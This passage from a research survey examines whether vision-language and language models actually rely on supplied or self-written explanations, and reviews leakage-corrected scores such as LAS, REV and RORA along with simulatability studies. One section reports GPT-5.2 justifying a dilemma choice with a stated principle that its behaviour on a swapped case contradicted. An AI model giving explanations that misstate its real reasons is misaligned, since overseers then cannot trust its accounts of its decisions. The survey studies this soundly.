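The last two rows show that both models can use a scene graph. Without the image, the wrong graph cuts the smaller model's accuracy by more than half and the larger model's by 34 points. The wrong graph makes almost no difference when the models also have the image.

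The right graph improved the smaller model's accuracy by 4.5 points, and the wrong graph improved it by 4.4. Nearly all of the gain must therefore come from something other than the graph's content, perhaps its format or the extra text. If the smaller model had detected the mismatch and relied on the image instead, its accuracy should have fallen back to about 40%. It is hard to rule out that the larger model did this, since even the right graph didn't improve its score.

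Yamaguchi and colleagues propose a remedy that makes the rationale count. It computes the probability of each possible next word $y$ twice, once from the image $x$ and question $q$ and once from the rationale $r$ and question, and multiplies them:

$$\hat{p}(y) \propto p(y \mid x, q)\; p(y \mid r, q)^{\lambda}.$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives the rationale more weight. This improved accuracy on several benchmarks, and it helped more when GPT-4 supplied better rationales. The models' own rationales evidently contained information that the models didn't use when answering in the ordinary way. The formula would also give weight to a false rationale, so it makes the answer depend on the rationale whether or not the rationale is correct.

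*Mimicking or Reasoning* similarly found that the correctness of the reasoning in worked examples had little effect on how well vision-language models answered. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that models rarely changed their answer once they had settled on one, however long they kept reasoning. *Relational Bottleneck Models* (November 2026) still treats it as an unsolved problem that a model given both an image and a rationale does not need to base its answer on the rationale.

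These models do not ignore all explanations. Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, gave two models human explanations for questions about images, and both reached near-perfect accuracy. The human explanations were for the correct answers, whereas the scene graphs came from models that had already seen the image and mostly repeated what it showed. A model may well use text only when it adds something to what the image already shows.

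*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) also found that supplied reasoning strongly affects a model that plans movement through a scene. The model's performance collapsed when the researchers inserted a fixed piece of reasoning. Because the model might simply have copied words such as "turn right" from that text, they ran a second test with plausible but wrong reasoning, changing only the direction words and leaving the description and analysis of the scene intact. Performance collapsed by a similar amount, which the researchers take as proof that the model follows the conclusion of the reasoning and isn't merely matching words.

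But a model that only copied direction words would collapse in the same way. If anything, the result favours copying, because the model changed direction even though the analysis still supported the original one. A better test would be to delete the direction words and change the analysis so that the road on the left is blocked. A model that follows reasons should then turn right.

### Changing the order, or the evidence itself

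In their main experiment, Liang and colleagues had the model explain before answering in one condition and after answering in the other. They measured how often the two answers agreed.

The effect was sometimes large. On image and text pairs that contradict each other, Qwen2.5-VL had an F1 score of 79.2% when it explained first and 52.1% when it answered first. F1 combines the share of contradictions the model found with the share of its reported contradictions that were real. After training on explanations in both orders, the scores were 87.4% and 88.4%.

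Liang and colleagues interpret agreement between the two orders as a sign that explanations reflect the model's reasoning, but it could equally mean that explanations make no difference. In one image-matching task, LLaVA gave the same answer in both orders 98.7% of the time while scoring 0.8%, apparently because it almost always picked the first image. Disagreement is better evidence that writing the explanation affects the answer, although some of it arose because models that explained first more often produced output in a format the scoring program couldn't read.

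Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, leave the text alone and change the evidence it cites. Their models judge whether an image persuasively conveys a message, such as "Make coffee at home", and explain why. If a model cites a coffee machine, an image editor weakens or removes it, and the model judges the new image. With $\hat{y}$ for the original verdict, $m$ for the message, $I$ for the original image and $I'$ for the edited one, the test computes

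$$\Delta = \log p(\hat{y} \mid I, m) - \log p(\hat{y} \mid I', m).$$

A positive value means the model became less confident in its verdict, so the cited evidence probably mattered. Random edits served as a control. Human annotators judged that about 75% of the edits meant to weaken the evidence did so.

Training on explanations raised the average accuracy of the models' own explanations about the image from 61.5% to 79.3% and made them more consistent with the models' verdicts. But the untrained models were the most sensitive to changes in the evidence they cited. Lee and colleagues suggest that training taught the models to mention more details, including some that hardly affected the decision. So an explanation can become more accurate while becoming a worse guide to what changes the answer.

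### Separating ignoring from rejecting

A model that keeps its answer when given a false explanation may not have used the text at all, or may have processed it and detected the error. A model that switches may have done so because of the reasons given, or may have picked the option that the text named. These cases can't be distinguished by counting correct answers.

The first improvement is to record which answer the model switches to. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) designs each change to imply a particular new answer and counts only switches to that answer. Suppose false explanations reduce a model's correct answers from 90 to 60 out of 100. If the model switches to the option that the explanation supports in all 30 cases, it followed the explanation. If its new answers are spread evenly over the wrong options, the explanation probably just confused it.

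Invented facts deal with rejection. A model can't dismiss a claim about a made-up material on the basis of what it already knows. Suppose equal blocks of two imaginary materials, brellium and torvite, stand in the rain for a minute, and the question is which gains less weight. The explanation is one of four sentences:

| Fact supplied | Correct answer | Answer of a model that picks the first material named |
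|---|---|---|
| Brellium soaks up water faster than torvite. | Torvite | Brellium |
| Torvite soaks up water more slowly than brellium. | Torvite | Torvite |
| Torvite soaks up water faster than brellium. | Brellium | Torvite |
| Brellium soaks up water more slowly than torvite. | Brellium | Brellium |

Both materials appear in every sentence, so matching words doesn't help. A model that always picks the first material, always picks the last, or gives the same answer regardless of the sentence will get two of the four right. To get all four right, a model has to work out which material absorbs less. Asking which block gains more weight would reverse all the answers and catch a model that had learned to link "slowly" with the first material.

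However, success with invented facts shows only that a model can use an explanation. On a real question, it may be able to answer correctly without one. A useful compromise is to test the model on real questions that it repeatedly fails to answer unaided. On these, it is less able to reject a false explanation, and a true one can help it more. If it follows true and false explanations equally often, it is using the text without being able to check it. If it follows only the true ones, either it has stored relevant information that it couldn't apply without help, or the false explanations contain errors that it can detect from the question alone.

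## Scores that correct for answer leakage

Altering explanations requires writing a new text for every question, and the right alteration depends on the task. A more convenient method would be a single score for how much an explanation helps, excluding the effect of any answer it gives away. Researchers have proposed several such scores since 2020, mostly to grade explanations that models write, but the scores apply equally well to gold explanations.

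These scores all measure what a reader, usually a separately trained model, gets from an explanation. They therefore rate the explanation and do not by themselves show how a given model uses it.

### The plain accuracy difference

The corrections all start from the same quantity, accuracy with the explanation minus accuracy without it:

$$\mathrm{acc}(IR \to O) - \mathrm{acc}(I \to O).$$

If O is another model's answer, this measures how much the explanation helps a simulator predict that model. Wiegreffe and colleagues use the correct answer instead, because heavy noise in their experiments made the models' own answers impossible to predict. Later papers call the version with the correct answer RQ, for "rationale quality". The two versions are the same for gold explanations, which explain the correct answer.

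The difference can be negative. Sun and colleagues had a model write CoS-E-style explanations without seeing the answer. T5's accuracy was 43.9% with these explanations and 57.0% with the question alone, a score of −13.1.

Text that only states the answer can get the highest score on this scale. StrategyQA is a set of true-or-false questions that require combining several facts. For the question of whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the gold explanation is that he is a person, that horses are bigger than people and that people can ride horses. *RORA* reports that gold explanations of this kind raise accuracy by 13.8 points, while the sentence "The answer is True" (or "False", as appropriate) raises it by 40.6 points. If the simulator never errs when it reads that sentence, its accuracy without any explanation must have been 59.4%, and no other text could raise it by more.

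In *FRAME*, Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) do not consider this a fault. They treat the difference as a measure of whether an explanation is consistent with an answer. Since the bare answer is fully consistent with itself, they require a good score to rate it highest, and they check existing scores against this requirement. On e-SNLI, the bare answer raised the accuracy of a pretrained T5 simulator by only 9.1 points, compared with 54.8 points for a copy of T5 that started from random weights.

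Chan and colleagues conclude that pretraining confounds the score, and they recommend simulators without it. A simpler reading is that the pretrained simulator could already predict most answers from the two sentences, so it had little room to improve. On this reading, the simulator without pretraining gains more because it has less prior knowledge, not because it uses explanations better. Their result still shows that the plain difference depends on the simulator's prior knowledge as well as on the text. They also concede that an answer alone reveals very little about anyone's reasoning, and they urge researchers to move beyond scores of this type.

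### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

In 2020, Hase and colleagues proposed the first correction, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS). A simulator, in their case T5, predicts each answer three times: from the question and explanation together, from the question alone, and from the explanation alone. Its input always includes the answer options. For item $i$, let $s_i$, $q_i$ and $k_i$ be 1 if the simulator is right in the first, second and third case, respectively, and 0 otherwise.

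An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator finds the answer from it alone, that is, if $k_i = 1$. With $n_1$ leaking items and $n_0$ others, the score is

$$\mathrm{LAS}_1 = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,k_i=1}(s_i - q_i), \qquad \mathrm{LAS}_0 = \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,k_i=0}(s_i - q_i),$$

$$\mathrm{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{LAS}_0 + \mathrm{LAS}_1\right).$$

Here is an example with invented counts:

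| Group | Items | Right without the explanation | Right with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 800 | 560 | 800 | 30 points |
| Not leaking | 200 | 120 | 130 | 5 points |
| All | 1,000 | 680 | 930 | 25 points |

The plain difference is 25 points. LAS is only 17.5 points, the average of 30 and 5, because leaking explanations get half the weight even though they make up four fifths of the items.

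One simulator has to handle all three kinds of input, so Hase and colleagues randomly drop either the whole question or the whole explanation from some of the training examples. Without this step, the simulator relied too heavily on explanations and did badly when given only the question. That would have lowered $q_i$ and made explanations look more helpful than they were.

On CommonsenseQA, though, tuning set the share of training examples with only an explanation to zero, so the simulator first received an explanation without its question during the leakage test. Because an unfamiliar format tends to lower accuracy, some leaking explanations may have been classified as nonleaking.

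The next table gives results for human explanations and for two kinds of generated explanation. In the first kind, a model picks an answer and then explains it. In the second, a model writes one explanation for each option, and a second model chooses among them.

| Explanations | CommonsenseQA: simulator accuracy | CommonsenseQA: LAS | SNLI: simulator accuracy | SNLI: LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 90.11% | 14.73 | 98.36% | 4.31 |
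| Model answers, then explains | 92.31% | −1.31 | 99.97% | 4.34 |
| Model explains every option | 88.53% | 10.32 | 99.84% | 6.74 |

On CommonsenseQA, explanations written after the answer help a simulator predict the model's answers more than human explanations help it predict people's answers. They would rank first on simulator accuracy alone, but their LAS is slightly negative, so they must mostly be restating the answer.

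About 85% of the human explanations leak by this test, and T5 answers about 69% of the questions correctly without an explanation. If the simulator's accuracy without the explanation was also about 69%, the human score of 14.73 combines a gain of roughly 24 points for leaking explanations with one of 5 points for the rest. The second estimate is uncertain, because changing the assumed 69% by two points in either direction moves it to as low as about 3 or as high as about 8. On SNLI, where about 97% leak, the same arithmetic gives a gain of about 11 points for leaking explanations and a loss of about 2 for the others.

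So even the adjusted score consists largely of the gain from explanations that leak the answer, which contribute 15 of the 17.5 points in the invented example. Averaging the groups reduces the effect of leakage but doesn't remove it, and readers would learn more if $\mathrm{LAS}_0$ and $\mathrm{LAS}_1$ were reported separately.

### Checking LAS against people

Three of the researchers acted as the simulator for 600 items, some with human explanations and some with generated ones. They never saw the same item in two roles, so this took 1,800 responses.

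People agreed with T5 about leakage on 468 of the 600 items, with a rank correlation of 0.53. In most of the disagreements, people found the answer from an explanation that T5 had classed as not leaking. This happened with 87 of the 214 explanations in that class, so about 40% of the supposedly leak-free group leaked by human standards, at least in this sample, which the researchers had balanced across T5's categories.

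T5 and people agreed less on $s_i - q_i$, the effect of a single explanation, with a rank correlation of 0.29. The explanation corrected T5's wrong prediction in 159 cases, but it did the same for people in only 50 of them. People could often already predict the answer from the question. LAS measures what an explanation adds for T5, and a reader with more background knowledge would need less explanation.

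Hase and colleagues also collected 902 sets of ratings from Mechanical Turk workers, who scored explanations from 1 to 5. The ratings did not track LAS. The strongest predictor of a rating was whether T5 could find the answer from the explanation alone, so the workers tended to prefer explanations that leak the answer, although the differences were only a fraction of a point. Ordinary quality ratings therefore can't validate a score designed to discount leakage.

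### Where LAS breaks down

The leakage test counts lucky guesses as leakage, so with three options a third of uninformative explanations land in the leaking group. These explanations add little or nothing to accuracy in that group, which lowers $\mathrm{LAS}_1$. Hase and colleagues tried replacing the yes-or-no test with calibrated probabilities sorted into 2 to 100 bins. The scores typically moved by less than a point, so the sharp cut-off seems to matter little.

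Group size is a bigger problem. If only 20 of 1,000 explanations don't leak, one changed prediction among those 20 shifts LAS by 2.5 points, while one among the other 980 shifts it by 0.05. A small group can therefore make LAS imprecise even on a large dataset. On the SNLI development set, which has almost 10,000 items, the explanations that a model wrote after answering had a LAS of 2.70 with a 95% margin of error of 8.59.

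Frequent leakage shrinks the non-leaking group until its average is mostly noise. If every explanation leaks, $n_0$ is zero and the score is undefined. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) objects that frequent leakage can override the averaging, but this is not quite right as stated, since the leaking group gets half the weight however large it is.

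The choice of simulator can change whether a score is positive or negative. Human explanations for SNLI scored 4.31 with T5 and −1.09 with RoBERTa-Large, although the margin of error for the negative score includes zero. Three training runs with T5 gave SNLI scores of 4.31, 1.68 and 5.34. The CommonsenseQA scores varied less across runs, at 14.73, 15.46 and 16.16.

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, avoid the grouping by withholding explanations at test time. A student model learns to imitate a teacher from examples with explanations, then predicts the teacher's answers to new examples. It can't copy an answer encoded in the positions of the highlights, because it sees no highlights during the test.

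The result depends heavily on how the student model is trained. With 600 training examples of film reviews, BERT's accuracy was 75.5% without explanations. Experts' highlights raised it to 81.5% when the researchers pushed BERT's attention towards the highlighted words, but accuracy was 75.2% when BERT was trained to predict the highlights as a second task. The method also measures only whether explanations teach something that carries over to other examples, and a fact about hamburgers may be essential to one question but useless for the rest.

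### REV: information beyond an empty restatement

LAS and the plain difference both count right answers, so an empty restatement of the question and answer can score as well as a real explanation. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) instead compares each explanation with such a restatement and gives credit only for what the explanation adds.

It measures this as usable information. Ordinary information theory assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, for whom an encrypted answer is as informative as a plain one. Usable information counts only what models from a chosen family $\mathcal{V}$, such as all versions of T5 that training could produce, are able to extract. If $Y$ is the answer, $B$ the empty restatement and $R$ the explanation, the reader's remaining uncertainty is

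$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[b](y)\right],$$

where $f[b](y)$ is the probability that model $f$ gives to the answer $y$ after reading $b$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over examples, and $\inf$ picks the lowest value that any model in the family achieves. The conditional usable information in the explanation, written $I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y \mid B)$, is the drop in uncertainty when the reader gets $R$ as well:

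$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, R).$$

In practice, Chen and colleagues train two copies of T5. One, $g'$, reads only the restatement, and the other, $g$, reads the explanation and the restatement. The score of a single explanation is

$$\mathrm{REV}(x, y, r) = \log g[r, b](y) - \log g'[b](y),$$

with $x$ for the question from which, together with $y$, a program builds $b$. If the explanation raises the probability of the answer from 0.5 to 0.9, the score is $\ln 1.8 \approx 0.59$ nats, the unit for natural logarithms. An explanation that adds nothing scores zero, and one that points to a different answer scores below zero.

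For a question about where mushrooms stay fresh, the restatement is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." An explanation has to improve on this restatement. To check that mentioning the answer isn't enough for a high score, Chen and colleagues took 250 ECQA answers and found knowledge-base sentences that contain those answers but are unrelated to the questions. These sentences scored 0.26 on average, compared with 1.14 for the human explanations. For a question about how a dog communicates with another dog, the sentence "Bark is covering" scored −4.37.

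Human explanations averaged 1.39 on QuaRTz, 0.79 on ECQA, 0.24 on CoS-E and 0.08 on e-SNLI. This order fits what people have found about these explanations, but the scores need careful interpretation. QuaRTz questions have two options, so a reader who finds them equally likely has only 0.69 nats of uncertainty. The average can be as high as 1.39 because $g'$ doesn't receive the question or its options. It receives a finished statement and has to identify which words were the answer.

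The low e-SNLI score has two possible causes. Chen and colleagues attribute it to formulaic explanations of the type "A implies B". The other possible cause is that the restatement already reveals the label, as the word "indicates" does in the restatement for one entailment pair, "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach". If $g'$ gives the right label a probability of 0.95, even a perfect explanation can add only $\ln(1/0.95) \approx 0.05$ nats.

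*RORA* mainly objects that when the restatement reveals the answer, $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B)$ is close to zero, which leaves REV little to measure. It also notes that people judge an explanation after reading the question, while REV's evaluator receives only the restatement. Repeating the question can therefore earn a high score because it adds information. Someone who has "Rio de Janeiro is known for disco" and then reads "What town is known for disco?" can find the answer by comparing the two. In the paper's tests, repeating the question scored 0.436 under REV, while human ECQA explanations scored only 0.284.

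REV also does not measure whether an explanation is true. Chen and colleagues applied it to the chains of thought of two older models, GPT-3 and LaMDA, which answered 77% and 59% of CommonsenseQA questions correctly. Their average REV scores were 0.92 and 0.99. LaMDA scored slightly higher despite being less accurate; its reasoning supported its answers, whether or not they were right.

### RORA: an evaluator that has to ignore the leak

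With $R_L$ for the leaking part of an explanation $R$, the quantity that *RORA* aims to measure is the information in the rest, given the question $X$:

$$S(R) = I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \setminus R_L \to Y \mid X).$$

Because the two parts are entangled, the method trains an evaluator that gains nothing from $R_L$. This takes three steps.

1. A small model learns to predict the answer from the explanation alone. A standard technique called integrated gradients then estimates how much each word contributed to the prediction, and words with a high average contribution count as leaks.
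2. A version of T5 fills in the flagged words again, once for every possible answer. For true-or-false questions this produces two copies of the dataset, one with wording that suits "True" throughout and one with wording that suits "False". The correct answers stay as they were.
3. An evaluator trains on all the copies together, with a penalty unless the same way of reading is best for each copy.

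Explanations that end by stating the answer all end with "The answer is True" in the first copy and "The answer is False" in the second, whichever answer is correct. That sentence no longer predicts the correct answer, but the facts about people and horses still do. Words that the small model flagged by mistake often remain, because T5 tends to restore a word that the question makes likely.

If $\Phi$ is the evaluator, $e$ one of the possible answers and $\mathcal{L}^e$ the evaluator's prediction error on the copy written to suit $e$, training minimises

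$$\sum_{e}\left(\mathcal{L}^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, \mathcal{L}^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\rVert^2\right).$$

The second term is the penalty. The evaluator's output is multiplied by a number $w$, currently 1, and the penalty applies if changing $w$ would reduce the error on that copy. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and is 10 in the main experiments. Between 1 and 20, higher values of $\lambda$ brought the scores of explanations with and without a stated answer closer together. Above 100, all scores fell towards zero, apparently because the evaluator was unlearning useful features too.

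The final score uses the original, unedited explanations. With $\Theta$ for a second model that learns to answer without explanations,

$$\hat{S}(R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\Phi(y \mid x, r) - \log p_\Theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

### The scores side by side

*RORA* compares scores on four texts for each StrategyQA question: the gold explanation, the same explanation with the answer stated at the end, an empty restatement, and the stated answer alone. A score that corrects for leakage should be high and similar for the first two texts and near zero for the last two.

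| Score | Gold | Gold plus stated answer | Empty restatement | Stated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain difference (RQ) | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| Uncorrected information | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| RORA with T5 | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| RORA with DeBERTa | 0.381 | 0.348 | 0.026 | 0.024 |

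The first two rows are differences in accuracy and the rest are in nats, so values can only be compared within a row. "Uncorrected information" is RORA without its three steps, with an evaluator trained directly on the question and explanation.

That row shows the original problem most clearly. Two equally likely answers leave $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats of uncertainty. The stated answer removes 0.673 nats, or 97%, while the gold facts alone remove 0.121. Adding the facts to the stated answer makes no difference, because the answer has already removed nearly all the uncertainty.

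LAS fails in both ways described above. It gives an empty restatement more than five times the score of the gold facts, and it is undefined when every text leaks.

The uncorrected row also shows why REV performs poorly. The empty restatement supplies 0.505 of the 0.673 nats, so an explanation can add only about 0.17. REV's value for the stated answer, 0.147, is close to that limit. Gold explanations can't actually carry negative information, because in theory an evaluator can always ignore extra text and do no worse on average. Their negative value must come from imperfect training or from differences between the training and test items.

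RORA works as intended with both evaluators, but the DeBERTa version extracts more than three times as much usable information from the same gold facts as the T5 version. A RORA score is therefore meaningful only relative to its evaluator. This is inherent in measuring usable information, because a better model can use more of the information in the same text.

The second column also shows why we can learn little about a particular model from such scores. RORA gives the gold explanation plus the stated answer 0.119, about the same as the explanation alone. An ordinary model given this text in its prompt could still get nearly every question right by copying the last sentence. Unlike the model under test, RORA's evaluator was trained with a penalty for copying, so it ignores the leaked answer.

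REV does better on ECQA, where the options change from question to question. It gives 0.284 to gold explanations, 0.271 to gold explanations with the answer added, 0.013 to empty restatements and −0.010 to stated answers. The RORA scores, in the same order, are 1.30, 1.33, 0.325 and 0.025. LAS still ranks the stated answer first, at 0.506 compared with 0.365 for gold explanations.

### Agreement with human ratings

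REV and RORA have both been tested against the judgments of Mechanical Turk workers, who answered nearly the same questions in each case. They said whether an explanation justified the answer and, if so, how much it added beyond the question and answer. These questions match what the scores are supposed to measure, so the judgments are a fairer test than the general quality ratings that LAS failed to predict.

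To test REV, workers rated four kinds of explanation for 230 ECQA questions: human ones, ones written with the correct answer in view, ones written after the model's own answer, and ones written before it. That is also their order from highest to lowest average rating. REV's average scores gave the same order, but LAS and RQ swapped the last two. One swap among four averages is weak evidence that REV matches human ratings better than LAS and RQ do.

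*RORA* used 229 StrategyQA questions, each with explanations from four models, and correlated the scores with the ratings across the 916 individual explanations.

| Score | Pearson correlation | Spearman rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| REV | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| RORA | 0.36 | 0.37 |

REV's correlation is close to zero, which is unsurprising if the restatement leaves so little to measure on this dataset. RORA's correlation of 0.36 is clearly better but modest, since it means the score accounts for about 13% of the variation in the ratings.

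*RORA* also reports that its scores rank the four models as people do, with GPT-4 first, followed by GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Flan-T5. RQ and the uncorrected information give the same ranking, so it isn't evidence that correcting for leakage improved anything. The evidence for RORA comes from the correlations and the constructed texts.

### Do small models find only shortcuts?

RORA's first step assumes that whatever a small model learns from an explanation is a leak because, according to *RORA*, such models "won't be able to learn reasoning features". The small model is FastText, a very simple text classifier, for StrategyQA, and a small network called an LSTM for ECQA.

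A better justification may be that this model never sees the question, so whatever it learns must work without it, which is nearly the definition of answer leakage. A model of any size can learn nothing from a statement like "A woman is a person".

The assumption can fail in two directions. One is that a small model may miss a leak that a stronger one would find. The empty restatements test this because they contain only the question and the answer, so any score above zero must come from a leak the small model missed. They score 0.043 on StrategyQA (with T5) and 0.325 on ECQA. The ECQA score is a quarter of the gold score and not far below the 0.398 for the human explanations in CoS-E.

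This also casts doubt on the score of 1.30 for gold ECQA explanations. Five equally likely options leave 1.61 nats of uncertainty, so if the model without explanations does no worse than guessing, 1.30 is at least four fifths of the most any text could add. *RORA* doesn't test for ECQA's sentence-order cue, and a method that flags individual words is poorly suited to catching it. Scoring explanations with their sentences shuffled would be a simple check.

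The small model may also make the opposite error and flag words that carry real content, such as "Mexico" in the explanation about coffee. It flags more words when the threshold is lower. With the DeBERTa evaluator, lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.01 reduced the score of empty restatements on StrategyQA to about zero, while the gold explanations still scored well. This is reassuring for StrategyQA, whose gold facts seldom state the answer, but less so for explanations in which the fact and the answer share a word.

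### Newer scores that ask a different question

Work from 2026 mostly avoids these difficulties by changing the test. The simulator receives the model's original answer both with and without the explanation, and has to predict the model's answer to a related question. An explanation that only repeats the original answer therefore gives the simulator no new information.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use this design with a score called normalized simulatability gain:

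$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

The two accuracies are the simulator's with and without the explanation. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the explanation removes 6 of the 20 points of error, and the score is 30%. Dividing by the error without the explanation corrects for the ceiling that made gains on SNLI look small, but the score becomes unstable when that error is small.

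The experiment covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of cases. A pair might describe two patients who differ in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. Each model said whether the first patient had heart disease and explained why, and five other models predicted its answer for the second. Seeing the explanations reduced the predicting models' errors by between 11% and 36.5%. A model's own explanations helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones, which suggests that the explanations contain something specific to the model that wrote them.

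About 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, misled every simulator. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve.

Hong and Roth (2026) apply a similar test to question answering in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. They drew 1,204 pairs of questions about the same Wikipedia passage and had GPT-5 mini predict how three open models would answer the second question. Giving GPT-5 mini a model's step-by-step reasoning about the first question raised exact matches by 18 to 24 points, while giving it a short justification written after the answer raised them by only 3 to 4 points.

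Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of Llama 3's own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. About three quarters of the gain apparently came from information about the passage that would help predict any competent reader's answers.

Asking a related question doesn't always prevent leakage, because if the two questions are too similar, an explanation of one can state the answer to the other. In one of Hong and Roth's examples, the second question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning given to the simulator already included a remark that the passage doesn't mention this office, and the model then responded "no answer". *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the same two-stage comparison with yes-or-no questions. Its human participants are told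 to predict the answer of a "robot" instead of giving their own.

Language models may not keep those two tasks separate. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models simulate text classifiers, such as one that predicts a person's occupation from a short biography. The simulators were given examples with explanations and then predicted the classifier's labels for new texts. The classifier had mislabeled half of these texts, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, simulators scored above 70% without seeing any examples or explanations, so they must have shared at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Explanations changed their predictions only slightly.

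For the occupations dentist, physician and surgeon, one method described "dentist" with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another listed "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against that label. The simulators' average score was 0.712 with either method.

One existing remedy replaces the class names with labels such as "Class_0" so that simulators can't answer from general knowledge. Poché and colleagues then added a deliberately empty explanation, saying only that Class_0 goes with "surgeon". It beat every real explanation method, even though the simulators received no explanations with the test items. Deleting the class names from explanations wouldn't fully solve this, because a synonym would also reveal the class. Poché and colleagues recommend including an empty explanation in every comparison of explanation methods, and testing simulators on more of the classifier's mistakes,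 where knowing the correct label doesn't help.

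## Accuracy when the gold explanation is missing or machine-written

A question-answering system in real use has no gold explanations for new questions. It can learn from explanations during training, or it can generate its own. Either way, most of the accuracy gain from having gold explanations at test time usually disappears, and accuracy can fall below that of a model that never received an explanation.

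### What survived of the CoS-E gain

Rajani and colleagues tried both approaches. They trained GPT, a language model OpenAI released in 2018, to write a CoS-E-style explanation from the question and its options, without using the answer key. BERT then received these explanations in both training and testing.

| Explanations BERT received | Three options (validation) | Five options (test) |
|---|---|---|
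| None | 63.8% | 56.7% |
| Human, in training only | 65.5% | 58.2% |
| Generated, in training and testing | 72.6% | 55.7% |

On the three-option questions, generated explanations give about a third of the 26-point oracle gain. Human explanations used only in training raise accuracy by 1.7 points, or about 16 of the 950 questions, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

On the five-option questions, the generated explanations score 1 point below the baseline. A test of about a thousand questions can't reliably rank three scores this close together, but the earlier gain of almost 9 points disappears. Rajani and colleagues found that many of the explanations for questions BERT got wrong contained the right answer. For example, for a question about where to store spare linens near your socks, GPT generated "dresser drawer is the only place that you can store linens", but BERT still didn't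 choose "dresser drawers".

The gain on the three-option questions may come from GPT's guess at the answer rather than its reasons, since GPT is a second model with its own knowledge and its explanation can reveal that guess. Rajani and colleagues point out that only 43% of the generated explanations contain any of the options, but a near-synonym can also identify an option. A useful control would have been to give BERT the option GPT predicted, without an explanation.

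The 10% improvement reported in the paper's abstract is the difference between BERT with generated explanations (64.7% on the three-option test) and the previous best result, from a GPT system (54.8%). BERT given human explanations only during training reached 60.2%, so more than half of the improvement didn't require explanations at test time.

### How a model comes to depend on explanations

Sun and colleagues trained T5 with an explanation for every question and then withheld the explanations in the test.

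| Explanations in training | Tested with explanations of the same kind | Tested without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 57.00% |
| CoS-E | 78.46% | 48.24% |
| ECQA, sentences shuffled | 96.56% | 38.08% |
| ECQA, original order | 97.79% | 31.44% |

The last model answers 1,194 of the 1,221 questions correctly with explanations but only 384 without them. T5 trained without explanations answers 696 correctly.

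The usual training method accounts for this. It minimises $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. If $z$ is the score from which the model computes that probability, then

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = -(1-p),$$

so each training step raises the correct answer's score in proportion to $1-p$. Suppose the question alone gives $p = 0.5$, while the question with its explanation gives $p = 0.98$. The push towards the correct answer is then 25 times weaker with the explanation. Once the model can get the answer from the explanation, it has little reason to learn to get it from the question.

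The unfamiliar format probably also lowered accuracy, because these models had never seen a question without an explanation. But all three faced this problem, and the models trained on explanations that made the answer easier to find lost more accuracy. The comparison is imperfect because ECQA explanations are longer than CoS-E ones, so removing them changes the input more. Each row also seems to come from a single training run.

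Leaving out some explanations during training prevents most of the damage to accuracy when explanations are missing at test time. When only 30% of the training questions had an ECQA explanation in its original order, T5 scored 97.46% with explanations and 53.64% without them. Compared with training on an explanation for every question, accuracy was a third of a point lower when the explanation was present and 22 points higher when it was absent.

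A model can come to depend on explanations even when they don't leak the answers. After training with one of QuaRTz's non-leaking statements for every question, T5 scored 64.67% without the statements, about 6 points below its baseline. A fall in accuracy when explanations are missing therefore shows that the model depends on them, but it doesn't show whether the model was using their content or a surface feature.

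### Explanations written without the answer key

Sun and colleagues also trained T5 models to generate explanations from the question and answer options, then used these explanations to train and test a second T5 model. With a generated explanation for every question, the second model scored 43.90% when the generator was trained on CoS-E and 44.64% when it was trained on ECQA. Both scores are more than 12 points below the baseline.

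They suspect that generated explanations introduced too much noise. But if the explanations had been useless in training, T5 should have learned to ignore them and scored close to 57%. It evidently learned to follow them, because the second model scored 93.37% when given human ECQA explanations, which it had not been trained on.

A likely reason is that the generated explanations were more reliable in training than in testing. The model that wrote them had been trained on human explanations of the same training questions, so it could partly reproduce them, including the answers they revealed. It had to guess on the test questions. Sun and colleagues don't test this, but it could be tested by training an explanation-writing model on half of the training questions and using it to explain only the other half.

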